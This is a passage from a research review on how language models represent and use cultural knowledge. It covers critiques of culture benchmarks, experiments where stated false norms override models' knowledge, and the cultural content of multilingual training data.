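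Including a neutral option can affect the results even more. An earlier study had found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal values when they forced the model to express a preference, but when they added "no preference" as an option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

Asking models to answer as someone from a particular country did not make them reliable substitutes for that country's people. With one such prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced the ratio to 1.9. Part of the distance may arise because a country's figure combines many people's answers, whose differences partly cancel out, while a model gives a single answer.

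*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries lay close together near the middle of the scale. A model can then appear well aligned with a country just because that country's real values are also near the middle, so the study adjusts its measure of alignment for the tendency to give every country average values.

Khan and colleagues do not think that survey tests are fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance, as in the experiments on human contact, and look for changes that would overturn a result. Averaging over several formats would also help. Rewording a question can change people's answers too, and the study doesn't compare how large this effect is in people and models. It does show that small differences between models in a single format mean very little.

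### Can one answer speak for a culture?

Many tests allow only one correct answer for a country, even though its inhabitants may disagree. In *BLEnD*, an average of only 3.16 out of five people supported the most popular answer to a question. *CulturalBench* kept only questions for which at least four of five people agreed on an answer. This helps remove bad questions, but it also removes questions on customs that people in a country disagree about.

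AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, make this part of a broader criticism. Anthropologists usually study culture as something that people continually interpret and argue about, and not as a list of traits. AlKhamissi and colleagues examined 20 tests and identified six recurring faults:

- relying on online sources that over-represent Western, urban people;
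- treating countries as cultures;
- letting a few annotators represent a whole group;
- reducing moral judgements to survey scales;
- assuming agreement where people disagree;
- removing the context that gives behaviour its meaning.

The last fault matters for understanding because the same act can mean different things in different situations. Whether it is rude to refuse food may depend on who is offering, how often they have offered, and whether the guest is ill. A question that omits these details can only test knowledge of a general rule.

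AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend working with social scientists and members of the culture from the start, recording disagreements as part of the data, and observing how models act in realistic interactions. They accept that countries can be useful as one layer of analysis among several.

The criticism that tests treat countries as cultures fits some tests better than others, and deciding which ones is partly a matter of judgement. AlKhamissi and colleagues make it of *BLEnD*, even though *BLEnD* has separate answers for West Java, Assam and Northern Nigeria and accepts any answer its participants gave. They don't make it of *NormAd* or *CulturalBench*, which both organise their questions by country or region. Another problem with *BLEnD* is that it uses the same questions for every region. Uzor and colleagues point out that it therefore includes a question about the main Thanksgiving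 dish in Northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving. Participants could answer that a question didn't apply to their culture, but a sensible test would leave such questions out.

A more practical defence of simple tests is that they can still reveal failures. A model that doesn't know what Iraqis call their banknotes lacks cultural knowledge under any theory of culture. Simple tests are also easy enough to repeat in many places, whereas an anthropologist may spend years in one. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test whether their recommendations would change which models rank highest, so it is unclear how misleading the existing rankings are.

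For disagreements with no single right answer, Hershcovich and colleagues propose evaluating how well a model supports its interpretation. Their example is a story by the Danish writer Karen Blixen, in which an elderly woman's arrival in Copenhagen resembles an arrival in the "new Jerusalem" of the Bible. One reader may see this as a sign of her approaching death, and another as a gentle joke about a practical woman inspecting heaven. Experts would first check a model's answer for errors such as invented quotations, then separately judge how well the evidence supports its reading and how plausible the reading is.

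The same method could work for customs. A model might explain that refusing food is polite in one family and hurtful in another, and experts could assess the model's reasons without agreeing on a rule. The method would still need qualified people, and their own traditions would influence what they regard as good evidence. Hershcovich and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to test whether experts who disagree about an interpretation can reliably judge how well it is supported.

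## Do models use the cultural knowledge they have?

Models often fail to use cultural knowledge that they can show when asked directly. This happens when a conversation hints at the user's country, when a prompt names the country, and most of all when a prompt makes a false claim about the country. Much of the evidence comes from small or older models. On the simplest task, larger models that first reason about the user show almost no gap between knowing and using.

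### Hints about the user

Measurement units make a clean test because they leave little to argue about. People in France give speeds in kilometres per hour whatever their region, age or family, so researchers needn't decide whose version of a custom counts. A program can check the answer by searching for "km/h", and the answer is unlikely to offend anyone. Miao and colleagues released CAPRI, a set of 4,992 conversations with users from ten countries. In 3,672 of them, the user asks about a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price.

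In one conversation, the user and the chatbot are looking at a photograph of an old tractor. The user mentions an article about it in *Le Monde*, says that production started on 15/09/1952, and asks how fast the tractor goes. The newspaper suggests a French user, and the date format rules out an American one, so the model should answer in kilometres per hour. In the American version, the newspaper is *The New York Times*, the date is 08/15/1952, and the answer should be in miles per hour. Neither the photograph nor the question contains a unit, so the model has to rely on the hints. The score depends only on the unit, so a wrong speed doesn't lower it.

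When the researchers asked the models directly where the user came from, the best model of each family named the right country about 80% of the time after one hint and almost always after two. The models' choice of units improved much more slowly. Even when the user said "I am from France", some of the gap remained.

The unit scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the ten countries use the metric system. A program that always answered in metric units and US dollars would be right in about 74% of the conversations. Without any hints, the models were right only 30 to 60% of the time. People who had lived in the relevant country and played the part of the chatbot chose the right unit 91% of the time, although that figure excludes participants who ignored the task or got most answers wrong.

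Letting the models reason before they answered helped, and telling them to work out the user's background first helped more. In the larger models, this instruction closed most of the gap. The larger models therefore knew both that the user was French and that the French use kilometres per hour, but often didn't combine these facts until the prompt made them. Smaller models still fell short with the same instruction. In a check of the written reasoning, the larger of two Qwen models explicitly linked the country to the unit in 97% of cases, and the smaller in 71%.

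A model's answers can change without the model adapting to a culture. Miao and colleagues also showed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite pictures of clocks and asked for the time of day. One hint about the user's country changed an answer from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, so the change hardly depended on which country the hint indicated.

A user's nationality nearly determines which units to use, but not which health advice would suit them. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested health advice with 60 invented users from six cultures, each of whom follows some norms of their culture and avoids others. The users' earlier chats reveal these preferences without naming the culture, for instance through the greeting "Namaste", a mention of halal food or a habit of deferring to elders. Each user then asks 52 health questions taken from online forums. GPT-5.2 wrote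 a checklist of what would suit each user and marked the answers against it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2's own answers met the checklist.

| What the model received | Norms the user follows | Norms the user avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Only the health question | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| The user's earlier chats as well | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| The chats and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
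| An explicit statement of the user's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% |

The right-hand column hardly changes, even between a model given no information about the user and one given a full description. Generic advice usually suits someone who avoids a traditional norm, so a model can get these scores with little adaptation. The left-hand column is a better test of adaptation, and the earlier chats raised scores there by only three percentage points.

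The low scores in that column probably exaggerate the problem. As in *CultureForest*, an answer can lose points for leaving out something irrelevant, such as who makes the family's decisions when the question is about a skin rash. The marking was also unreliable. Two people who checked a sample agreed with each other 74% of the time, and GPT-5.2 agreed with them only 64% and 62% of the time. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

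### Naming the country

If a model misses hints, the obvious remedy is to tell it the country. Arif and colleagues did this in CultureLens, released in October 2026, which contains 9,261 everyday scenarios from 75 countries. The expected behaviour comes from the Cultural Atlas, the reference work that *CultureForest* also uses. Depending on the version of the test, a model either chooses between two behaviours or gives advice in its own words. The table shows the percentage of answers that fit the documented custom.

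| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, no country named | 44 | 40 | 52 |
| Advice, country named | 58 | 63 | 75 |
| Choice, country named | 76 | 84 | 87 |
| Advice, country named with a false norm | 18 | 16 | 43 |
| Choice, country named with a false norm | 36 | 29 | 44 |

When the country was named, the models chose the fitting behaviour from two options in 76 to 87% of cases, but recommended it in open advice in only 58 to 75%. Some of this difference has causes other than unused knowledge. Guessing is right half the time with two options but almost never in open advice. Some advice also failed only because it was incomplete. Asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma reasonably suggested thermal baths, museums and walks, but left out family, which the documented norm was about. The automatic markers were also stricter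 than people, accepting about 49% of the answers in a sample where people accepted 59%.

He and colleagues found an even larger gap with taboos. In English, GPT-4o-mini recognised a taboo but then broke it in its advice for 68% of the taboos tested. Their measure of recognition seems lenient, though, because they credit the model with recognising 95% of the taboos when it answered only 76% of the yes-or-no questions about them correctly. The model may therefore have had only patchy knowledge of some of the taboos in that 68%.

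When a prompt doesn't name a country, models default to the customs of a particular one. On such prompts, the CultureLens models' advice fitted the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other 70. They recommended using colleagues' first names, filling silences in meetings and giving opinions equal weight regardless of age. Naming the country reduced the difference to between 7 and 9 points.

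Arif and colleagues found the same default inside the models. A model converts a prompt into long lists of numbers and produces its answer from them. The researchers recorded these numbers just before the first word of the answer, with and without the country named, and measured the difference. Naming the United States changed the numbers less than naming any of the other 74 countries, in all three models. Naming a country also tended to make the answers fit that country better when it changed the numbers more, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. A model given no country thus behaves much as if the prompt had said "United States". The default is more American than generally English-speaking, since naming New Zealand produced only the 31st-smallest change in Gemma.

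Naming a country is sometimes not enough to make a model use what it knows about that country's customs. Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote 450 scenes set in Iran, most of which called for taarof, a form of ritual politeness. In the scenes that called for it, five models tested in English gave the expected reply 34 to 42% of the time. People with no Iranian background did so 42% of the time and native speakers 82%, though each group had only 11 members. In the scenes where taarof was out of place, the models gave the expected reply 76 to 93% of the time. Removing the words "in Iran" made little difference to the larger models' results, so those models had hardly been using the mention of Iran.

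Translating the scenes into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 37% to 69% and GPT-4o's by 33 percentage points. The translation didn't explain taarof, so the models must already have had much of the relevant knowledge. They may have learned it mainly from Persian text, which would explain why they use it more reliably when the prompt is in Persian than when it is in English and mentions Iran.

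In another experiment, adding twelve examples to the prompt, one for each kind of situation, raised Llama 3's score from 37% to 58%. Gohari Sadr and colleagues take this as a sign of latent knowledge, but the model could also have learned the pattern from the examples.

The non-Iranians scored about as well as the models, for partly different reasons. Some found the expected replies rude or insincere by their own standards. In one scene, a host presses chocolate on a guest who is full, saying "I won't take no for an answer". The guest is expected to accept out of respect, but one participant answered, "Excuse me? I said no!"

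A model can also give the correct reply for the wrong reason. When a woman offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o insisted on paying because "it's customary in our culture for the man to cover the meal". Taarof requires a friend to insist regardless of the other person's gender. GPT-4o gave the expected reply to women 44% of the time and to men 31% of the time, so some of its success with women probably came from a gender stereotype.

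### Contradicting what the model knows

In CultureLens, adding a false norm to the prompt reduced the share of fitting advice to between 16 and 43%. When the models had two options, they picked the fitting one less than half the time. This is worse than chance, so the false norm drew them to the wrong answer.

How closely the models followed the norm depended on where it seemed to come from. Arif and colleagues kept the wording of the norm the same and changed only its presentation. The table shows the percentage of fitting advice.

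| Presentation of the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to a guide to local customs | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| No source | 18 | 15 | 48 |
| Attributed to hearsay | 31 | 45 | 86 |
| Followed by the user's own doubt | 43 | 60 | 91 |

People also trust a guidebook more than a rumour, so this isn't foolish in itself. But the models made little use of their own cultural knowledge. Naming the country should have made the mistake easier to detect, but it made Llama and Gemma more likely to accept it. The same happened with true norms. Gemma called the claim that people usually point with their chins a trick question, but accepted it when told that the scene was in Samoa, where this is the custom. Naming a country seems to make the models more likely to accept a claim about customs, whether or not the claim is true.

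A model can follow a false norm even when it has the relevant cultural knowledge. In one answer, Qwen wrote that authority in Egyptian families often lies with the eldest, but that the prompt "explicitly overrides this general cultural norm", treating the false norm as a rule of the exercise. Qwen attributed the norm to the prompt in 12 of 15 sampled answers that followed a false norm, while Llama presented it as the country's real custom in 12 of 15. CultureLens counts both as failures, but Llama's answers are more likely to mislead the user.

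Arif and colleagues tested whether the false norm had erased the models' knowledge or only overridden it. A model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets the model use earlier words when processing later ones. The researchers left the false norm in the prompt but blocked attention to it from everything after the user's message.

Cutting the connection raised the share of fitting advice from 18 to 58% in Llama and from 14 to 67% in Gemma, almost exactly the scores the models reached on the same scenarios when the prompt contained no norm. The false norm had overridden the models' knowledge without removing it. Where a model had given fitting advice when told only the country, the share rose from 26 to 89% in Llama and from 18 to 86% in Gemma. Where the model had not known the custom, the share rose only from 7 to 14% in Llama and from 7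 to 26% in Gemma.

This result is not very surprising, because a model that can't use a sentence should answer as if the sentence weren't there. The location of the override is more informative. Cutting the connection in four of Llama's 32 layers produced 73% of the effect, and cutting it in six of Gemma's 48 produced 86%. A related experiment, which erased the norm at different depths, also worked in Qwen. In all three models, true and false norms affected the answer at the same depth, so the models seem to process a stated norm the same way whether or not it is correct.

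Arif and colleagues also tested whether the models register the conflict internally. They identified how a model's internal numbers differ between a true and a false norm for the same country, and used this difference to predict which answers would not follow the false norm. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the prediction scored 0.58 for Llama and Gemma and 0.73 for Qwen. All three models register some conflict, but it is clearly linked to the answer only in Qwen.

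### Did training teach culture or distrust?

Further training made the models resist false norms, but it probably taught them how to treat claims about customs more than the customs themselves. Arif and colleagues fine-tuned the models on scenarios from 67 countries and kept eight countries for testing. One version of the training used only prompts that named the country. The other added prompts with values, true norms and false norms, along with example answers that corrected the false norms. The table shows the percentage of Llama's advice that was fitting for the eight test countries.

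| Training | Country only | With a true norm | With a false norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 92 | 17 |
| Prompts that name the country | 67 | 100 | 6 |
| The same, plus prompts with values and true and false norms | 68 | 86 | 86 |

The fuller training raised the three models' rate of fitting advice to between 85 and 93% when the prompt contained a false norm, and they did about as well on new countries as on familiar ones. The simpler training improved Llama's advice when the prompt contained no norm, but made the model even more likely to follow a false one. Better knowledge of customs doesn't protect a model from false claims about them.

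The last row of the table shows that, after the fuller training, Llama gave fitting advice in 68% of cases when it had only the country but, surprisingly, in 86% when the prompt also contained a false norm. The false norm probably helped because the researchers created it by reversing the true one. For example, a model might not reliably predict whether Indonesians open presents as soon as they receive them. If the prompt claims that they do, and the model treats that claim as probably false, it can infer that they wait.

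The model still followed true norms 86% of the time, so it hasn't learned to contradict every claim and must have some way of telling true norms from false ones. It may be using its knowledge of the country, because recognising a false claim is easier than recalling a custom unaided. Or it may be reacting to the wording, since a language model wrote the false norms and they may read slightly differently from real ones.

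A stricter test would use the same sentence for two countries, one where it is true and one where it is false, much as He and colleagues do with the green hat. Researchers could also choose customs with several plausible alternatives, so that ruling one out doesn't reveal the correct one.

The training did cause some general distrust. When the norm was true, the trained models gave fitting advice five to seven percentage points less often than the untrained models. Arif and colleagues also report that the trained models were less willing to follow a genuine request from a person in the scenario. For example, if a guest in Indonesia asks the host to open a present straight away, the host should probably do so, whatever the usual custom.

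### Why does the knowledge go unused?

One explanation, which Miao and colleagues favour, is that models store the relevant facts but don't connect them. Their results support this, because telling a model to identify the user's country first closed most of the gap without adding any facts. The improvement from Persian prompts also fits this explanation, as does the finding by Calderon and colleagues that models can fail to recall stored facts until they reason about them.

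Some failures come instead from gaps in the knowledge itself. Eriksson and colleagues asked models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies would find various everyday behaviours. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. For many behaviours, they were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. If a model's estimates for two countries are nearly the same, it will give people in both similar advice even when it uses all the knowledge it has.

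Another possibility is that post-training gives models default habits, such as giving advice that suits an American office. The preference for American customs makes this plausible, but Arif and colleagues didn't compare models before and after post-training, so their results can't show when the habits arose. The evidence on units suggests that the habits have more than one source. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite always gave prices in dollars when it had no hints. Miao and colleagues found "USD" about twice as often in a large collection of web text as all the other currencies they tested combined, so pretraining could explain this. But the same model preferred metric units for speed, even though imperial ones are more common in the web text. Running the same conversations on a model before and after post-training would help to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

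The models might also be right to avoid guessing a user's culture, since a guess based on a name can lead to stereotyping, but this doesn't explain the results on units. The prompt explicitly asked for an answer suited to the user's cultural background, and a model that gives a French user miles per hour is still making a guess, and a worse one than kilometers per hour. A careful assistant might have given both units, but the required format allowed only one. Caution also doesn't explain the results from CultureLens, where the prompt named the country. Caution is a more plausible explanation for the results on health advice, where wrongly assuming that a patient wants her elders involved could do harm. Yet GPT-5.2 accommodated only 22% of the norms that users followed even when the prompt stated them.

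A competent adviser also needs to know when people set a norm aside. Native Persian speakers, for example, didn't always give the reply that taarof called for. *Whose Norms?* (2026) finds that models often apply norms more rigidly than people do. They treat public courtesy as binding where people would allow someone to put comfort first, and they insist more on the symbolic rules of gift-giving.

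### Larger and newer models

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The CultureLens models have between 8 and 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. CAPRI tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters and one commercial model, which Google designed for speed. The taarof study used models from 2024. *CCBENCH* included stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these are no longer the latest.

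Newer models may do better. In CAPRI, larger models gained more from reasoning about the user's background, and many recent models reason before they answer without being told to. The strongest models may therefore have closed most of the gap on units.

Open-ended advice is less certain to improve in the same way. In *CCBENCH*, asking models to reason about cultural cues raised their scores by only three to five percentage points on average. In *CultureForest*, leading models from 2026 still made mistakes when the prompt gave them the relevant norms. Qwen, the largest and newest of the CultureLens models, resisted false norms best when they had no source, but did no better than the others when they came from a guide to local customs. That case is worth testing on the strongest models, because a chatbot that searches the web gets most of its cultural information from pages that look reliable.

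## Does text in more languages bring knowledge of more cultures?

Training a model on text in more languages gives it descriptions of more places, but doesn't reliably teach it how people there live. Models give more culture-specific answers about cultures that their training text often describes. Text in a new language may not describe its speakers' culture, especially if developers translated it from English. Even with plenty of local text, a model can fail to recognise a local dish because the dish's name is also an ordinary word.

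### How much of the training data is about culture?

For *The Culture Funnel* (2026), Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues used a language model to label 5.6 million items from ten datasets by subject, task, location and type of cultural content, if any. They used a separate program to identify each item's language. The table shows the share of items with cultural content in four public datasets from different stages of training.

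| Stage | Dataset | Cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on web pages | CulturaX | 65% |
| Example instructions | Dolci Instruct | 12% |
| Preference ratings | UltraFeedback | 18% |
| Worked reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline in the share of cultural content from one training stage to the next, but the share is larger in the preference data than in the instruction data that usually precedes it.

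Part of the drop after pretraining comes from a change in the mix of subjects. Mathematics makes up 42% of the instruction items and 89% of the reasoning items, but less than 0.1% of the web pages. If every subject had kept its pretraining share of cultural content, the overall share in the instruction data would still have fallen to about 35%. The rest of the drop, from 35% to 12%, occurred within subjects. In the humanities and arts, for example, the share fell from 88% to 49%.

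The drop within subjects may be partly due to the method. Sahu and colleagues labelled the whole text of each web page but only the prompts in the later datasets, and a long page has more chances to mention a festival or a currency than a one-line request. Labelling only the prompts also misses some of what post-training teaches. A request for help opening a meeting may contain nothing cultural, but the example answer can still teach a model American office manners.

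The definition of cultural content is broad enough to include a request to translate a fantasy title into Brazilian Portuguese and a sum about the cost of a wedding in rupees. Three native speakers per language also labelled a sample of prompts. Their agreement on cultural content ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had seven categories to choose from, so some may have agreed that a prompt was cultural but disagreed about the type. The 65% is therefore rough, but labelling errors can hardly explain the gap between 65% and 0.8%.

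These shares don't show that post-training damages cultural knowledge. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much cultural data a model needs or how much it forgets in the later stages.

### What does another language add?

Sahu and colleagues also added languages to each dataset one at a time, starting with English and then going from largest to smallest. The share of cultural content stopped rising, but the number of places kept growing. They conclude that adding languages alone will not ensure balanced representation.

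If the cultural share of a dataset stays at 65%, doubling the dataset still doubles the amount of cultural text. The number of places the text covers and the amount of text about each are better guides to cultural coverage than the share. The table shows the two most common places in the cultural web pages of six languages.

| Language | Most common place | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | Brazil (74%) | Portugal (11%) |
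| Amharic | Ethiopia (73%) | Turkey (3%) |
| German | Germany (63%) | Austria (9%) |
| Spanish | Spain (32%) | Mexico (13%) |
| Arabic | Egypt (19%) | Saudi Arabia (11%) |
| English | United States (18%) | India (8%) |

More Amharic text would mostly be about Ethiopia, but more Spanish text would probably include over twice as much about Spain as about Mexico, even though Mexico has more than twice the population. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (2022) points out that taking equal amounts of text from each language doesn't balance cultures, because the sources within a language are unbalanced.

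Translation adds a language without adding places. A maths problem about a baseball game is still about baseball in Swahili.

### Training on the cultural part of the data

Sahu and colleagues tried two ways of using their labels, both with Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model. They translated 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages, which gave them about 3.1 million examples.

In the first trial, they fine-tuned the finished model further on the 15% of examples with cultural content. Its score for judging social norms on *NormAd* rose by 0.2 points, but its scores fell by 0.8 points for facts about daily life on *BLEnD* and by 5.0 points in mathematics.

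In the second trial, the researchers fine-tuned a version of the model that had only been pretrained, using all the examples, once with the labels and once without. The labels appeared in the prompts and at the start of the example answers, though the researchers randomly left many out. The labelled version scored 8.0 points higher on norms and 6.0 points higher on a test of stereotypes. The mathematics score didn't change, and the score for facts was 1.0 point lower.

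The 8-point gain depends heavily on how the researchers ran the test. The table shows the change in the norms score for four versions of it.

| Version of the norms test | Fine-tuning on cultural examples | Adding labels |
|---|---|---|
| Several languages, direct answer | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| Several languages, reasoning first | +0.4 | −3.9 |
| English, direct answer | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| English, reasoning first | +1.2 | −3.7 |

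The labels may have taught the model to identify the country and the type of question before answering. This would resemble the instruction to work out the user's background, which helped models choose the right units of measurement. It would also explain why the labels improved judgements without improving recall of facts, but not why they lowered scores when the model reasoned first. Sahu and colleagues report a single run of each version, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

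Neither trial tested whether text by local people adds cultural knowledge, because all the examples came from English. New cultural material may work better. *Marco-MoE* (2026) reports that adding machine-written text on cultural topics to pretraining raised scores on local knowledge.

### Do better language skills bring better cultural alignment?

A model's command of a language is a poor guide to whether it reflects the opinions of people who speak that language. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested six models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying people on an issue, without naming a country, and calculated the share of imagined answers in favour. They then compared these shares with real survey results from countries where people speak the language.

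In Google's Gemma 2 family, models with better language skills matched the surveys more closely in all four languages. In three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, this link was significantly positive only in English, and it was negative in Dutch. The contrast between languages partly reflects the cutoff for statistical significance, since the Portuguese estimate of 0.09 missed it but was close to the English estimate of 0.11.

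Each family contains only three models, which differ in more than their language skills. For example, the larger Gemma models might match the surveys better because they follow instructions better. The OpenAI models also differ in their post-training, which could hide a benefit of language skills. The study measured how well models handle a language, not how much text in that language they were trained on, so it can't show what additional text would do. It does show that a model can be competent in Dutch and still match American values better than Dutch ones, as five of the six models did when they answered in Dutch. None of the models leaned towards the United States when they answered in Portuguese.

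A model's consistency across repeated questions predicted its match with the surveys better than its language skills did. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, because random variation weakens any correlation. According to a standard formula in statistics,

*measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the model × reliability of the survey)*

Suppose a model's repeated answers correlate at 0.25 and the survey's reliability is 0.81. Even a model whose underlying opinions matched the country's perfectly would score only √(0.25 × 0.81) = 0.45. The best scores in the study were around 0.4, so some models may have been closer to national values than they appeared. This problem is in addition to the effects of question format that Khan and colleagues found.

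### Models built for India

Regional models are a more direct test because their developers set out to serve a particular population. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six models built for India with six global ones and found that the Indian models were no closer to Indian values or practices.

On 94 survey questions about values on which Indians and Americans disagree, three of the Indian models gave answers significantly closer to American opinion, and the other three were roughly neutral. In one survey, 53% of Indians said that military rule would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 17% of Americans. Sarvam-M, one of the strongest Indian models, put 98% of its probability on "very bad". Only 63% of Americans chose that answer, so the model didn't reproduce the spread of opinion in either country.

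For practices, Agarwal and colleagues could compare some Indian models with the global models their developers had started from. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions from *CulturalBench* that each model answered correctly.

| Global model → Indian model | Questions on India | Questions on the US |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 |
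| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 |

With only 46 questions on India, a change of two points is about one question. The drop was much larger on a test of etiquette in India. Mistral 3.1 classified about 61% of the Indian scenes correctly and Sarvam-M about 35%, a difference of seven or eight scenes out of 29. In one scene, a guest in India passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral 3.1 classified this as unacceptable, but Sarvam-M classified it as acceptable.

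These comparisons don't isolate the effect of Indian data. The Indian developers often started from a global model that had not been post-trained, but Agarwal and colleagues compared the Indian models with the post-trained version. Some Indian models may therefore have scored lower because their general post-training was worse. Gajendra, for example, lost almost as much on questions about the United States. Gajendra and Airavata also stayed near chance on etiquette even when the prompt stated the rule, so they probably had trouble with the task itself.

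The projects also added little text written by Indians. The developers of Airavata, Gajendra and another model, Nanda, machine-translated English instructions into Hindi or other Indian languages. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that a small amount of translated material can't outweigh pretraining on mostly Western web pages. This explanation fits Krutrim-2 less well, because an Indian company appears to have pretrained it from scratch and it still leaned towards American opinion.

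*MSQA* (2026) offers some evidence for the opposite view. Its comparison of French models fits the idea that native, regional text improves cultural knowledge. But those models also differ in design, training data and objectives, so the comparison can't establish the cause either.

Agarwal and colleagues also had 115 Indians write short texts, most of them with suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. When participants wrote about their favourite food or public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. It suggested a barbecue, an American way to celebrate independence, to someone writing about India's Independence Day. When the researchers told Sarvam-M that the user was Indian, all its first suggestions were Indian, but the descriptions remained generic, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

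### Tracing answers to pretraining text

Researchers can study the role of pretraining more closely when the training text is public. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo-7B, a small model trained mainly on English text that anyone can search. They had it complete sentences about, for example, what a Japanese neighbour probably likes to eat or is wearing. They collected 300 completions per topic for each of 110 cultures.

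They then searched the training text for each food and garment the model had mentioned. A document links miso soup to Japan, for instance, if the two appear reasonably close together and the document mentions Japan at least as often as all other cultures combined. Documents that mention other cultures somewhat more often count only if the soup and Japan appear within two sentences of each other. For each culture, Li and colleagues calculated

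*link score = documents linking the item to the culture ÷ all documents mentioning the item*

They compared the scores of all the cultures for which the model had named the item. If one culture's score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, they classed the association as memorised. They used a simpler rule for items that the model had named for five cultures or fewer.

By this method, the model had memorised associations for 46% of the different foods it named and 26% of the garments. But only about 4% of its answers on food and 1% of those on clothing contained a memorised item. Most answers named items such as chicken, rice or jeans, which the model gave for more than half of all cultures.

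The model had memorised more items for cultures that appear in more documents, with a correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. About 42% of its food answers for Mexico contained a memorised item, but none of its answers for Trinidad did. For cultures with little text, its answers more often included items from better-documented cultures, such as kimonos for Koreans.

Some of this borrowing is correct. The method links biryani to India, so it counts biryani for a Pakistani neighbour as borrowed, although people in Pakistan eat it too. Li and colleagues didn't remove documents and retrain the model, so the correlations don't prove that more text about a culture makes a model know more about it. But the correlations fit the experiments with invented biographies, in which additional varied text about the same people improved recall.

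### When a name is also an ordinary word

More text doesn't always help, because a name can appear often for reasons unrelated to the thing it names. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, collected 58,086 Arab and Western names of places, people, dishes and other things. They inserted samples of these names into social media posts in Arabic and English and asked models to pick them out. Llama 3.3 identified 81% of Arab places in Arabic but about 99% in English. For Western places, it identified 96% in Arabic and almost 100% in English.

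The main reason seems to be that many Arabic names are also ordinary words. "Makloube" is a dish, but the word also means "flipped", whereas "lasagna" has only one meaning in either language. Models did best with names that occur between 1,000 and 100,000 times in a large collection of web text, and worse with names that occur more than a million times, many of which have other meanings. For Arab countries where many place names are ordinary words, Llama's accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%.

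Text in other languages can add to the confusion. Persian and Urdu also use the Arabic script, and models had more trouble with Arab names that are common in text from such languages. For example, the name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane is spelled like the Persian word for "weight". More Persian text might therefore make a model worse at recognising the town, although Naous and Xu didn't test this by changing the training data.

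Tokenization may make the problem worse. It splits text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words, before a model processes it. Common words usually get their own token, so the dish's name and the adjective "flipped" are identical to the model until it uses the context. Models, particularly those with a very large Arabic vocabulary, did worst with single-token names.

Picking out a name is much simpler than understanding a culture. But a model that fails to recognise that a sentence is about food is unlikely to apply the right customs about eating.

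### Sharing facts without erasing differences

If models could easily use in one language what they had learned in another, a language would need less text of its own. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that this transfer develops early in pretraining and that a shared script helps. Results in Ukrainian, for instance, quickly followed those in Russian. So the overlap in spelling that causes confusion over some Arabic names can also help a model transfer facts between languages.

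Much of what a model learns in one language still doesn't transfer to another. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers removed Persian text about certain subjects from a model's training data but kept the English text. Most of what the model learned about those subjects in English was not available to it in Persian.

The language of a question also affects which culture shapes a model's answer. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that another model could usually tell which language's culture an answer reflected, even after researchers had translated all the answers into English. This can be useful, because someone who asks in Japanese whether to tip in a restaurant probably wants to know about Japan, where the usual answer is no.

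Developers who train models to give the same answers in every language could therefore erase correct differences. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, tested such training on three small models. The most reliable method was to train a model to rank the possible answers in the same order in each language, using questions with the same correct answer everywhere. They then asked one of the models, Qwen2.5, questions whose correct answers differ between English and Chinese. Its rankings in the two languages became more similar, but its accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in either language.

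The results were slightly worse when models answered in their own words. On *BLEnD* questions that didn't name a country, accuracy in languages other than English fell in six of nine comparisons, by at most 4.3 points.

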